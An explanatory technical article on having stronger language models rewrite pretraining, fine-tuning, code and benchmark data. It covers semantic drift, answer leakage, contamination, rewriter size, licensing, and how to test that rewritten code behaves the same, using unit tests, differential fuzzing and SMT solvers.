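# Using a stronger model to rewrite training and evaluation data: semantic drift, answer leakage and the validity of model-generated variants

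## What it means to rewrite data with a stronger model

Rewriting data with a language model means having the model produce a new version of an existing text, such as a web page, a program, an exam question or an instruction. Developers do this to get more or cleaner training text than they could collect. Researchers do it to test models on wording that is unlikely to have been in their training data. The existing text is the *source item*, the model that rewrites it is the *rewriter*, and the new version is a *variant*. The rewriter is usually stronger than the model that the variants will train or test, and is often proprietary.

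A developer sends the rewriter a prompt, such as a request to paraphrase the text below in the style of Wikipedia, followed by the source item. Long documents need extra processing before and after this step. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) split each web document into passages of at most 350 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which models process text), put each passage into a prompt template and ran the model. They then removed labels such as "Paraphrase:" from the output, discarded passages that broke off early, and joined the rest back into a document.

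If the source item has a *reference answer*, meaning the answer or set of tests used to score responses, the developer also has to decide whether the variant keeps that answer or gets a new one. Keeping the old answer takes no extra work, but it is correct only if the rewrite preserved the question's meaning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA produced new answers for a set of programming problems. A model worked concepts from physics, chemistry or mathematics into existing competition problems, and a reasoning model then solved each new problem from scratch. The accuracy of answers produced this way depends on the model that solves the problems.

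*BeyondWeb* (2025), from Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, distinguishes this "source rephrasing" from an older "generator-driven" approach, in which a large model writes stories or textbook chapters without a source document. A reader can at least compare a rephrased variant with its source to judge whether it is faithful.

### What people use it for

By volume, the text most often rewritten is web text for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of general text. Much of the web is badly written, and little of it is written as questions and answers. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news sentence about a stock that rose $2.11, or about 11 percent, to close at $21.51. The rewriting model turned it into a more formal sentence that kept all three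 figures, and also into a short series of questions and answers, starting with one about the closing price.

The second use is rewriting code. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA had the model Qwen3 32B rephrase all of its raw Python files, partly with prompts from SwallowCode, a dataset of rewritten programs. For example, the rewriter might take a function called `f` that keeps the items of a list `l` for which `x > 0`, rename it `keep_positive` and add a line of explanation. NVIDIA checked the results for syntax errors and ran Pylint, a program that flags poor style and likely mistakes. Neither check runs the code, so the function would pass both even if the rewriter had also changed `x > 0` to `x >= 0`, which would make it keep zeros. A *unit test*, a small program that calls the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, can catch this error if the input list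 contains a zero. Coding tests for models also use unit tests, and the usual score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single program sampled from the model passes every unit test for a problem. If researchers sample n programs for a problem and c of them pass, they estimate pass@1 for that problem as c/n, then average over the problems.

Developers also reword the instructions used in *fine-tuning*, the shorter stage after pretraining in which a model learns from examples of the behaviour they want, typically an instruction paired with a good response. They might change "Summarise this email in two sentences" to "What's the gist of the email below? Two sentences, please" and keep the old response, so that the model learns to handle many phrasings of one request. If the new wording drops the length limit, the old response still fits well enough, but the example no longer teaches the model to obey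 a limit. NVIDIA did something similar with question-and-answer data in pretraining for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), using a model to reword each question in a set on nationality law in three different ways.

The last use is rewriting tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with reference answers, and *accuracy* is the share of them that a model gets right. Researchers may rewrite the items to see whether accuracy holds when the wording changes ("What is the capital of Australia?" against "Which city is Australia's seat of government?"). They may also suspect that the model memorised the answers from its training data, and hope that new wording or new numbers will remove that advantage. But a rewrite can change the test itself. NVIDIA converted SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, into multiple choice for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and warned that the scores are not directly comparable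 with ordinary SimpleQA scores. With four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average.

### From WRAP to trillions of tokens

Later work on rephrasing web text followed the approach of Maini and colleagues. Their method, WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), used Mistral-7B, an off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters, to rephrase the public web corpus C4 in four styles: for toddlers, like Wikipedia, in terse scholarly language, and as questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because longer ones tended to lose information when rephrased. They also mixed original and rephrased text in equal parts, since a model trained only on clean prose may handle users' typos poorly. Pretraining was about three times faster. Models of about 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight general benchmarks with the mixture, compared with 47.4% with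 the same original text alone.

Maini and colleagues argue that the rewriter contributes style and no new knowledge. Their main evidence is that, across a sample of 1,000 documents, numerical representations of the meaning of source and variant are close together. This is reassuring about the average document, but two of their own observations seem to conflict with the claim. One rewritten web page about turkey burgers includes cooking times (about five minutes a side, then two to three under the broiler) that don't appear in the source passage as printed. The largest gain also came on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where a model trained only on rephrased text scored 44.0%, against 34.1% for one trained on the originals. They guess that the rewriter corrected misconceptions as it went, which would mean that it added some of its own knowledge.

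Training one model on the outputs of another is a form of *distillation*, in which the rewriter is the *teacher* and the model that learns from it is the *student*. Datology AI argues that distillation cannot fully explain the benefit of model-written data, because having a model summarise web pages produced training data nearly as good as Cosmopedia, a corpus that a large model wrote from topic prompts. That seems right, but a student could gain mostly from better presentation and still pick up some facts, errors and habits from its teacher. The benefit also depends on the quality of the source text. Pieler and colleagues repeated the WRAP experiment and gained up to 1.7 percentage points from mixing rephrased text into C4, but lost 0.1 points on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that its makers had already filtered for educational quality.

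A year later, *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the rewriter much more freedom. In its method, ReWire, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model treats a web page as a rough draft, reasons about what the page is for, and writes an improved version at least as long as the original. Adding the best of these variants to well-filtered web text raised average scores over 22 tasks by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points for student models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. About 82% of the added documents came from pages that a quality filter would have discarded. The method takes a lot of compute, roughly 88,000 GPU-hours per 100 billion tokens. *RePro* (2025) reports small, specially trained rephrasers that run up to 87 times faster.

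This freedom also lets the rewriter add claims that the source doesn't support. In one sample from Nguyen and colleagues, the source is a spam page of nonsense sentences stuffed with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The model turned it into a tidy guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The source supports none of the steps. The guide may still be decent training text, and the students' scores on TruthfulQA went up. But whether the instructions are correct depends entirely on the rewriter, so rewriting a source like this is almost the same as generating text from scratch.

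*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data "a standard component" of training. It also reports that, with most prompts, a rewriter of about one billion parameters worked as well as far larger ones, so a model that rewrites web text need not be very strong. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for training one open model, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text and 800 billion are code.

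A rewriting model's mistakes and mannerisms can also reach models whose developers never ran it, because rewritten datasets are published and reused. NVIDIA publishes much of its data under the name Nemotron, including web text rephrased by the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that Nemotron releases make up about 70% of its pretraining corpus, though only part of that text is rephrased. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Nemotron as the main source of its new English web text, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists 77 billion tokens of NVIDIA's rewritten code, which its developers used twice.

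### One word problem, rewritten four ways

A small example shows what can go wrong. The source item is this:

> Lena buys 4 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gives 9 pencils to her brother and shares the rest equally among 3 friends. How many pencils does each friend get?

Lena starts with 4 × 12 = 48 pencils, has 39 left after the gift, and each friend gets 13. Suppose every variant keeps 13 as its reference answer.

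| Variant | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Four packs of crayons arrive at Omar's house, 12 crayons to a pack. Omar hands 9 crayons to a sister, then splits what remains evenly between 3 classmates. How many crayons does each classmate receive? | 13 |
| Changed answer | Lena buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils. From each box she gives 9 pencils to her brother, and she shares the rest equally among 3 friends. How many pencils does each friend get? | 4 |
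| Method given away | Lena buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, so she starts with 48. Subtract the 9 she gives her brother, then divide by 3 to find each friend's share. How many pencils does each friend get? | 13 |
| Harder to read | Of the pencils which Lena, having purchased boxes numbering 4 and containing 12 apiece, retained upon her brother's receipt of 9, each of 3 friends was allotted an equal share, none remaining. What number fell to each friend? | 13 |

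The changed answer is a case of *semantic drift*, an unintended change of meaning (or, for a program, of behaviour) between source item and variant. Adding the three words "From each box" caused it. The error is hard to notice because the new problem makes sense and has a whole-number answer. In a test, a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong, and in training, the student learns from a wrong answer. Drift in real data can be just as slight. In another of the samples from Maini and colleagues, a survey's promise to save answers "anonymously" became a promise to keep them confidential, which is weaker because a confidential survey may still record names.

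In the third variant, the reference answer is still correct, but the rewriter has spelled out the three steps needed to reach it. This is *answer leakage*, where a variant contains the answer or part of the solution and the source item did not. A model that could not have planned the steps can now follow them, so its accuracy rises with no gain in ability. Rewriters that write helpful, explanatory prose by default seem especially prone to this.

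The fourth variant is correct and leaks nothing. But if accuracy falls on variants like it, the *target model*, the model under test, may be having trouble with the syntax rather than the arithmetic. This matters when the test is meant to measure a particular ability. Rewriters change reading difficulty even when nobody asks for hard text. Maini and colleagues measured C4 at a US school reading level of 7 to 8, its Wikipedia-style variants at about 10 and its question-and-answer variants at about 6.

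Even the sound variant can do harm if the pencil problem belongs to a benchmark and the crayon problem, with its solution, is in the training data. This is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their equivalents in training data. The crayon problem is a *semantic duplicate*, worded differently from the test item but teaching how to solve it. A common defence is to search for *n-gram overlap*, runs of n consecutive words or tokens that occur in both the benchmark and the training data. *Think Twice* (2026) reports checking its model's training data against benchmarks this way, with n set to 13. The pencil and crayon problems share no run longer than two words ("how many", "does each"), so the search would not find the duplicate.

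One failure is visible only across many variants. The turkey-burger page and a ReWire sample about blood transfusions both end with a paragraph or sentence that begins "In conclusion", though neither source passage has one. A single such ending is harmless, but a student trained on billions of rewritten documents may pick up the habit. The habit would then be a *teacher artefact*, a feature of the student that comes from the teacher rather than the source data. NVIDIA evidently had such artefacts in mind when it filtered "model-specific idiosyncrasies" out of some of the reasoning text for *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

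Somebody or something has to decide which variants to keep. This *validator* may be a person, a set of unit tests or an *LLM judge*, a language model with instructions to grade or compare texts. In NVIDIA's mixed-subject programming problems, an LLM judge picked the best of several candidates for clarity, difficulty and adherence to the intended kind of change. Validators make mistakes in both directions, and the figure that matters for whoever uses the data is the *residual invalid rate*, the share of bad variants among those that the validator accepted. If a fraction b of all variants is bad, and the validator catches a fraction c of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the good ones, the rate is

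b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose a stronger model writes 1,000 variants, 100 of them bad, and a validator rejects 80 of the bad ones and 45 of the 900 good ones. It accepts 875 variants, of which 20 (2.3%) are bad. If 300 of the variants were bad and the validator rejected the same share of good and bad ones as before, it would accept 725, of which 60 (8.3%) would be bad.

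## Choosing what must stay the same, the kind of rewrite and the rewriter

The residual invalid rate counts bad variants, so it means little until someone has decided what makes a variant bad. That depends on what the variant is for. Take a Python function that returns the highest of a list of scores:

```python
def top(scores):
    scores.sort()
    return scores[-1]
```

A rewriter told to tidy this up will probably replace the body with `return max(scores)`. Both versions return the same number for any ordinary list, but the original also leaves the caller's list in ascending order, and later code may rely on that order. On an empty list the original raises an `IndexError` and the rewrite a `ValueError`, so a program that handles only one of these errors will crash on the other. The rewrite could therefore break the program the original came from. As pretraining text, it is arguably better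 than the original because it is shorter and faster and doesn't modify its input.

A developer can settle most such cases in advance with a short specification for each use:

| Use | Must stay the same | May change | A bad variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test item | The reference answer, the information needed to reach it, and the skill the item tests | Names, setting, sentence structure | Keeps the answer but does one of the steps for the reader |
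| Code | Outputs and errors, side effects (files, printed text, changes to arguments), and the interface, meaning the names and parameters that other code uses | Internal variable names, comments, layout | `top` with `max(scores)` |
| Pretraining document | Factual claims, with their numbers, dates and degree of certainty | Style, order, format | "May reduce the risk" becomes "reduces the risk" |

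The row for test items is the hardest to apply. If a rewriter gives Lena "48 pencils in 4 boxes" instead of 4 boxes of 12, each friend still gets 13, but the problem no longer tests multiplication. Writing "a dozen pencils in each box" also keeps the answer but adds a small test of vocabulary. Dropping "equally" leaves the problem without a definite answer, and the omission is easy to miss because most readers would still say 13.

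A rewritten document keeps the facts only if it neither drops nor adds any. A summary drops facts, and the ReWire guide to OneNote added some. Dropped facts may be tolerable in pretraining, particularly if the original text is also in the mix. Added facts are worse because nothing in the source supports them. The specification should also cover errors in the source. If a web page gives Sydney as Australia's capital, a faithful variant repeats the mistake, while a helpful rewriter may correct it. The correction is probably good for the student, but a validator that only compares the variant with the source will count it as drift.

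### How much freedom to give the rewriter

Some rewriting needs no language model. A program can apply a fixed rule, such as replacing "Lena" with "Omar" or reformatting code to a standard layout. The same input always gives the same output, the program costs almost nothing to run, and a person can check the rule once instead of checking every variant. But fixed rules produce little variety, so a model that has memorised the pencil problem will probably recognise it with a new name.

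A developer can get more variety by letting a language model make edits from a closed list. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, describe an earlier method for code, by Jain and colleagues, that permits three edits: renaming variables, splitting code into smaller functions, and adding comments that set out the plan. A closed list makes the results easier to check because each edit can have its own test. After a pure renaming, for example, a script that restores the old names should recover the original program exactly. But a closed list leaves most faults in place, since edits like renaming variables don't make a slow algorithm faster.

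In a free rewrite, the model can change anything its instructions allow. This is the usual choice for web text, since no list of small edits will turn a badly written page into clear prose. The limits exist only in the prompt, and prompts differ a lot in how strict they are. Niklaus and colleagues reprint several. One from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's rephrased web corpus, includes the line "Do not add or alter details", whereas the Wikipedia-style prompt is just a request for a diverse paraphrase in high-quality English. The explicit ban probably helps, but a model can ignore it, so someone still has to compare the variants with their sources.

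Sometimes the developer wants the meaning to change. If each of Lena's boxes holds 15 pencils, the answer becomes (4 × 15 − 9) / 3 = 17, and a model that has memorised 13 gets it wrong. Edits like this are useful for testing memorisation and creating extra training problems, but every variant needs a new reference answer. Where a formula exists, a fixed rule is the safest way to produce that answer. A program can pick random numbers, compute the answer and reject numbers that make no sense, such as 14 pencils to a box, which would give each friend 15⅔ pencils.

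The risk is much greater when a language model writes both the problem and its solution. One of the prompts Niklaus and colleagues tested turns a web document into a word problem with a worked solution. They checked 10,000 outputs from each of six small rewriters and found that only 57% to 79% of the equations were correct, depending on the rewriter. That error rate may be tolerable in pretraining text, but it would make a benchmark's scores useless.

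For test items, it seems sensible to start with the most restricted kind of edit that could answer the research question, and to allow more freedom only if the variants are too similar to their sources.

### SwallowCode, stage by stage

SwallowCode, the dataset whose prompts NVIDIA reused, combines two filters, which only remove files, with two free rewrites. Fujii and colleagues started from about 41 million Python files in The Stack v2, a public collection of code. They first discarded the 9.7% that Python 3.10 could not compile, which left 36.7 million. Then they ran Pylint, which scores each file out of 10, lowered the scores of files that consist largely of comments, and dropped everything below 7, which left 24.1 million.

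Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then rewrote the remaining code twice. In the first pass, Style-Guided Code Rewriting, the model graded each file on ten criteria based on Google's Python style guide, such as descriptive names, type annotations and error handling. It then suggested improvements and wrote a new version. In the second pass, Self-Contained Optimization Rewriting, the model had to make the code run without outside dependencies and replace inefficient algorithms. If a snippet was too simple, it had to turn it into something "more educational and useful". Fujii and colleagues also tried a single prompt with all 19 instructions, but the model tended to follow some and neglect the rest.

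To measure what each stage contributed, they took Llama-3.1-8B and continued its pretraining for about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. Only the code differed between runs. They tested the students on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions to write from a description, and HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more unit tests. These are the pass@1 scores at the end of training, in per cent:

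| Code in the training mix | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Python from The Stack v2, unfiltered | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| After the syntax filter | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| After the Pylint filter | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| After the style rewrite | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| After the rewrite for self-containment and efficiency | 54.0 | 48.1 |

Fujii and colleagues report gains of about 1–2 points from filtering, 7–9 from the style rewrite and 5–6 from the last stage (nearly 7 going by the final HumanEval+ scores). The filtering gains are hard to tell from noise, since the HumanEval+ score of the student trained on style-rewritten code fell from 42.9% to 41.3% between two checkpoints 10 billion tokens apart. The rewriting gains are too large to explain that way. The researchers also had the same 70-billion-parameter model grade the files and dropped the weak ones instead of rewriting them. This gained less than a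 point and used nearly as much compute as rewriting.

Maini and colleagues mixed rewritten and original web text in equal parts, but the same mixture did badly for code. When half the code was style-rewritten and half was original, the student scored only 41.2% on HumanEval. Perhaps the original code was less necessary because 84% of the training mix was ordinary text.

These gains don't show that the rewritten programs still do what the originals did, and the last stage isn't meant to preserve that behavior. In that stage, the rewriter replaces algorithms, supplies missing dependencies, and may turn a script that prints a constant into a small worked example, and the average file grew from 548 tokens to 835.

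It is less clear that the style rewrite preserves behaviour. Fujii and colleagues write that it "does not modify the program semantics", but neither prompt includes an instruction to preserve behaviour, and a model that adds error handling or splits up functions can easily change it. They counted syntax errors in 100,000 outputs (0.73% after the first pass and 0.46% after the second) but report no test that runs the old and new programs side by side. They did notice one change to interfaces, because scores fell on MBPP, a benchmark whose unit tests call functions by names that break the style rules.

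A student could benefit from rewritten functions even if many of them behave differently from the originals. Suppose again that a rewriter turns `x > 0` into `x >= 0`. If it also renames the function from `keep_positive` to `keep_non_negative`, the result is still a good example of Python. It teaches something false only if the old name stays. So for training code, agreement between a program and its names and comments may matter more than agreement with the source. Someone who wants to reuse the old unit tests, or put the new code into a working system, needs it to behave as the source did.

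### Does a larger rewriter give better training data?

Fujii and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter rewriter throughout, so they couldn't tell whether a smaller one would have done as well. Niklaus and colleagues (2026) examined this question for web text. In their standard set-up, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 rephrased about 10.5 billion tokens from the best-rated part of FineWeb, a web corpus. They mixed the result in equal parts with original text and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student from scratch on 21 billion tokens. Then they varied the prompt, the rewriter, the source text and the mixed-in text, and averaged the student's scores over 12 benchmarks. The baseline student, trained on the web corpus DCLM without rewriting, scored 13.8.

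The prompt made the most difference. Students trained on text rewritten as word problems, tables, FAQs or tutorials scored between 14.3 and 15.3, while those trained on Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.1, below the baseline. The Nemotron-CC prompt that bans adding or altering details led to a score of 11.8, no better than training on the original text. The ban may not be the cause, since another prompt with a similar ban led to 13.2. Still, a developer who picks prompts by student scores alone has no reason to expect a faithful one.

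For the size of the rewriter, they used the word-problem prompt with five versions of Gemma 3 and students of several sizes. Two of the students did as follows:

| Student | 270M rewriter | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B parameters | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 6.2B parameters | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Scores improve from 270 million parameters to 1 billion and are roughly flat after that. In a separate set of 72 runs, changing only the random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so most of the differences above 1 billion are probably noise. With ReWire's more demanding prompt, however, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.6 and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.7.

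The average also hides a trend in mathematics. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, the smaller student's score rose with every increase in rewriter size, from 10.6 to 12.4, 13.5, 14.0 and 14.3. The 1-billion-parameter rewriter has a better overall average than the largest one only because of SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark on which its student scored 53.8 against 42.1. Averaged over the other eleven benchmarks, the largest rewriter's student did slightly better. The claim that larger rewriters don't help therefore seems too strong where the student has to learn from correct working.

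Other studies also find a plateau, though not at the same size. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares Llama 3 rewriters of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion rewriter produced consistently better data than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. Datology AI found that rephrased data raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter and by 3.7 with an 8-billion one. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the gains also stop growing as the rewriter improves. Models of 3 and 8 billion parameters benefited from text rephrased by a model of their own size, so a rewriter need not be stronger than the model trained on its output.

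These comparisons all judge a rewriter by how well a model trained on its output performs, and a rewriter can do well on this measure while making many errors. Among six rewriters of 1 to 2 billion parameters, SmolLM2 produced the training data that led to the best models, by a full point, but only 57% of its equations were correct and 23% of its supposed maths problems contained no digits. One published sample asks who the architect Paul Revere Williams was. Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's success to the variety of its output. Qwen 3 was the most accurate at arithmetic, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters.

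This kind of variety doesn't help in a benchmark, where one wrong equation can make an item invalid. A stronger rewriter is safer for test items and reference answers, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

### Proprietary or open

The results above make it hard to justify paying for a large proprietary model to rewrite bulk web text. The expense is easier to justify for difficult test items, where there are fewer variants to pay for and each mistake matters more. For training data, the terms of use may rule out a model regardless of its quality.

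Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses, customers own the output but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. OpenAI makes exceptions for fine-tuning its own models through its service and for models that classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers, also ban developing competing models, as well as using a program to extract output. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers also own their outputs but need the company's approval to train competing models. According to *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic's separate usage policy requires prior permission to train any AI model on outputs.

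So developers who train a general-purpose student on a proprietary model's rewrites will often need permission. Rewriting a benchmark seems to fall outside these bans, since nobody trains on the result. But OpenAI's ban uses the word "develop", so it may still apply if a company uses the rewritten test to improve a competing model.

Providers look for violations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method in general, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. The company's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data such campaigns obtain by 90 to 99%.

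Honest customers may be wrongly accused of distillation. Cornelißen recounts an anonymous post from November 2026 saying that Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster suspected that automated regression tests had triggered the accusation. Nobody has confirmed the story, but a job that sends a million near-identical rewriting prompts could look at least as suspicious, so it makes sense to ask the provider before running one.

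Open models come with licences too. Fujii and colleagues released SwallowCode under Meta's Llama 3.3 licence. Swallow Project, the group behind the dataset, wanted more permissive terms for the second version, so it switched to Qwen3-235B-A22B as the rewriter and released the data under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

Refusals are mainly a problem for tests. A rewriter may decline to rewrite questions about poisons or computer attacks, or soften them without saying so. For example, a target model might correctly answer 40% of a benchmark's 50 questions about toxic chemicals and 80% of its other 950, for an overall accuracy of 78.0%. If the rewriter refuses 30 of the 50, accuracy on the remaining 970 questions is 79.2%, even though neither the model nor the wording has changed. Comparing scores only on items that exist in both versions avoids this problem. Open models also refuse,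 but a developer can choose among many of them, and their refusals won't change overnight.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's agreement allows periodic updates and requires notice only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", which one that only makes the model wordier probably would not do. If such an update arrives halfway through a job, the two halves of the dataset will differ in style and the researcher will not see why. Using a model name tied to a fixed version, where the provider offers one, reduces this risk until the provider retires that version.

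Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can run the same rewriter years later, but the outputs may not match word for word. Models usually choose words partly at random, and small differences in hardware or software can change which word is chosen. With either kind of rewriter, the developer should save the variants rather than rely on regenerating them.

### What to record

For each variant, whether accepted or rejected, a developer should be able to look up the following:

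- **Model version.** The full name and the date of the request for a hosted model, or a checksum of the weights for an open one.
- **Prompt.** The complete text, including any system prompt and examples. One added sentence can change what the rewriter keeps.
- **Sampling settings.** The temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is), the length limit, the random seed if there is one, and how many candidates the model wrote for each item.
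- **Source identifier.** The dataset, its version and the item number, along with the exact passage that went to the model if the document was too long to send whole.
- **Rejected variants.** The text and the reason for rejection, such as a refusal, an output that broke off early or a failed check.

Rejected variants are often the most informative, though they are probably the ones developers are most tempted to throw away. In SwallowCode's style pass, the average length fell from 836 tokens to 548, partly because Fujii and colleagues discarded samples that were too long for the model to process and outputs from which they could not extract any code. Long programs are therefore scarcer in the finished dataset than in its source, and someone who saw only the accepted variants might conclude that the rewriter had made everything more concise. Developers also need the rejected variants to find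 good ones that the validator rejected by mistake.

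## Checking that rewritten code behaves the same

A rewritten program can be shorter, tidier and better documented than its source and still return a different answer. Two programs are *functionally equivalent* if they behave the same on every input. To apply this definition, a developer has to settle which inputs count, which behaviour counts and what environment the programs run in. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) makes all three explicit. Programs f and g are then equivalent over a set of inputs D if

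obs(f, x) = obs(g, x) for every x in D,

where obs(f, x) is everything the developer has chosen to compare when f runs on x, such as the return value, any error and any change to the arguments. The function `top` and its variant with `max(scores)` are equivalent if D contains only non-empty lists of integers and obs covers only the return value, but not if D includes the empty list or obs includes the order of the list afterwards.

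No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. To find out whether a program P stops, we could use the procedure to compare a function that runs P and then returns 0 with one that returns 0 immediately. If only the return value counts, the two are equivalent exactly when P stops. Testing every input is rarely practical either. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

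It is still possible to prove whether two particular programs behave the same, and for many pairs this is easy. But any automatic checker will sometimes be inconclusive, so in practice developers run a series of imperfect checks, starting with those that need the least compute.

### Compile, test, fuzz, prove

The easiest check is to compile the variant. In Python this finds only syntax errors, and a misspelt variable name goes undetected until the line that uses it runs. Compilers for Java and C++ also check names and types. Even so, compiling catches few of the mistakes that a strong rewriter makes. In *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models clean up competition programs in C++, Python and Java. Of GPT-5.4-mini's failed rewrites, 10.5% did not build, while 82.5% ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

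The next check is to run the source item's own unit tests on the variant. Suppose the source is a function that supplies a default value:

```python
def pick(x, d):
    return d if x is None else x
```

A rewriter told to simplify this may well produce a common Python idiom:

```python
def pick(x, d):
    return x or d
```

The expression `x or d` gives `d` whenever Python treats `x` as false. That includes `None`, but also 0, the empty string and the empty list.

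| Call | Source returns | Variant returns |
|---|---|---|
| `pick(None, 7)` | 7 | 7 |
| `pick(5, 7)` | 5 | 5 |
| `pick(0, 7)` | 0 | 7 |
| `pick("", "n/a")` | `""` | `"n/a"` |

Both versions pass a test suite whose only inputs are `None` and 5. Those inputs exercise both branches of the source, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But a shop that used the variant to read stock levels would show seven units of an item that is out of stock.

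Small test suites are especially likely to miss such errors. In LintEval, where each problem comes with 50 to 200 tests, about a fifth of GPT-5.4-mini's wrong-answer programs passed at least 90% of their tests. MBPP averages three tests per problem, and a program that passes exactly 90% of a large pool of tests has a 73% chance of passing three drawn at random.

*Differential fuzzing* makes up for the shortage of tests. A fuzzer generates thousands of inputs, and a script runs both versions of the code on each one and compares what happens. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that comparing programs this way is useful because nobody needs to know the correct outputs in advance. If two programs that should agree give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. When checking a rewrite, the source counts as correct even where it has a bug, unless the developer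 wanted the bug fixed.

The comparison script should give each version of `top` its own copy of the list. If both versions share one list, the source sorts it before the variant runs, which hides the difference in side effects. The script should compare types as well as values, because Python treats 0 and `False` as equal, so `pick(0, False)` would otherwise seem to give the same result in both versions. It also has to compare errors and printed output, allow for rounding in decimal numbers, and fix the random seed of any function that uses one.

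For small pieces of code, a developer can sometimes go further and prove that the two versions are equivalent. The simplest way is to run both on every valid input, which is practical for a function that takes a month and a leap-year flag because it has only 24. For larger sets of inputs, the developer can translate both versions into logical formulas and use an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for an input that makes the outputs differ. The solver returns such an input, reports that none exists, or stops without an answer. For `pick`, restricted to integers and `None`, it would return x = 0 and some d other than 0. Loops, text handling and calls to outside libraries make the translation harder. A proof also applies only to the language as the developer modelled it, so one that assumes 32-bit integers doesn't cover Python's larger ones.

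*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* calls asking a language model directly whether two versions are equivalent a weak oracle. Developers may still be tempted to do this instead of running these checks, particularly if the code depends on software they don't have. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes typical mistakes. In 11 cases the model went no further than a superficial similarity, and in 21 it got the general idea right but a detail of the execution wrong. The difference between `x or d` and its source is a detail of this kind.

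*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. GPT-5.4 identified 93.8% of 226 faulty Java rewrites produced by the automatic editing commands in programming tools. But 185 of the 226 were compilation errors, which a compiler can find without a model, and the programs averaged 11 lines. Every item was faulty, so the test didn't measure how often the model would reject a good rewrite. A model's verdict seems most useful for choosing which variants to fuzz further.

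Their collection also shows that rewriting code by fixed rules can change what it does. In one example, a command in IntelliJ IDEA moved part of a method into a new method. The original code read the first element of an array only if a condition held, but the new version read it before checking the condition and crashed because the array was empty.

### What it means to find no difference

Suppose a fuzzer tries n inputs and the two versions agree on all of them. If they really disagree on a fraction p of the inputs that the fuzzer might generate, and each input is an independent random draw, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

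p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*: if n random inputs show no difference, the disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 2,000 inputs the bound is 0.15%.

The two versions of `pick` show how little this may guarantee. If d is fixed at 7 and the fuzzer draws x uniformly from the whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, the versions disagree only at x = 0, which is one value in 2,001, or 0.05%. That is well under the bound, and there is a 37% chance that 2,000 draws all miss zero. If the fuzzer draws from all 32-bit integers instead, its chance of hitting zero in 2,000 tries is about one in two million. If it draws only positive numbers, it will never find the difference.

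The bound applies to the inputs that the fuzzer generates, not those that users will supply. Zero, for example, may be rare among random integers but is common among stock levels. A developer should add boundary values by hand, such as 0, 1, −1, `None`, the empty string, the empty list and a list with repeated elements. These don't count towards n because they aren't random, but they will often reveal more differences in behaviour than the random inputs.

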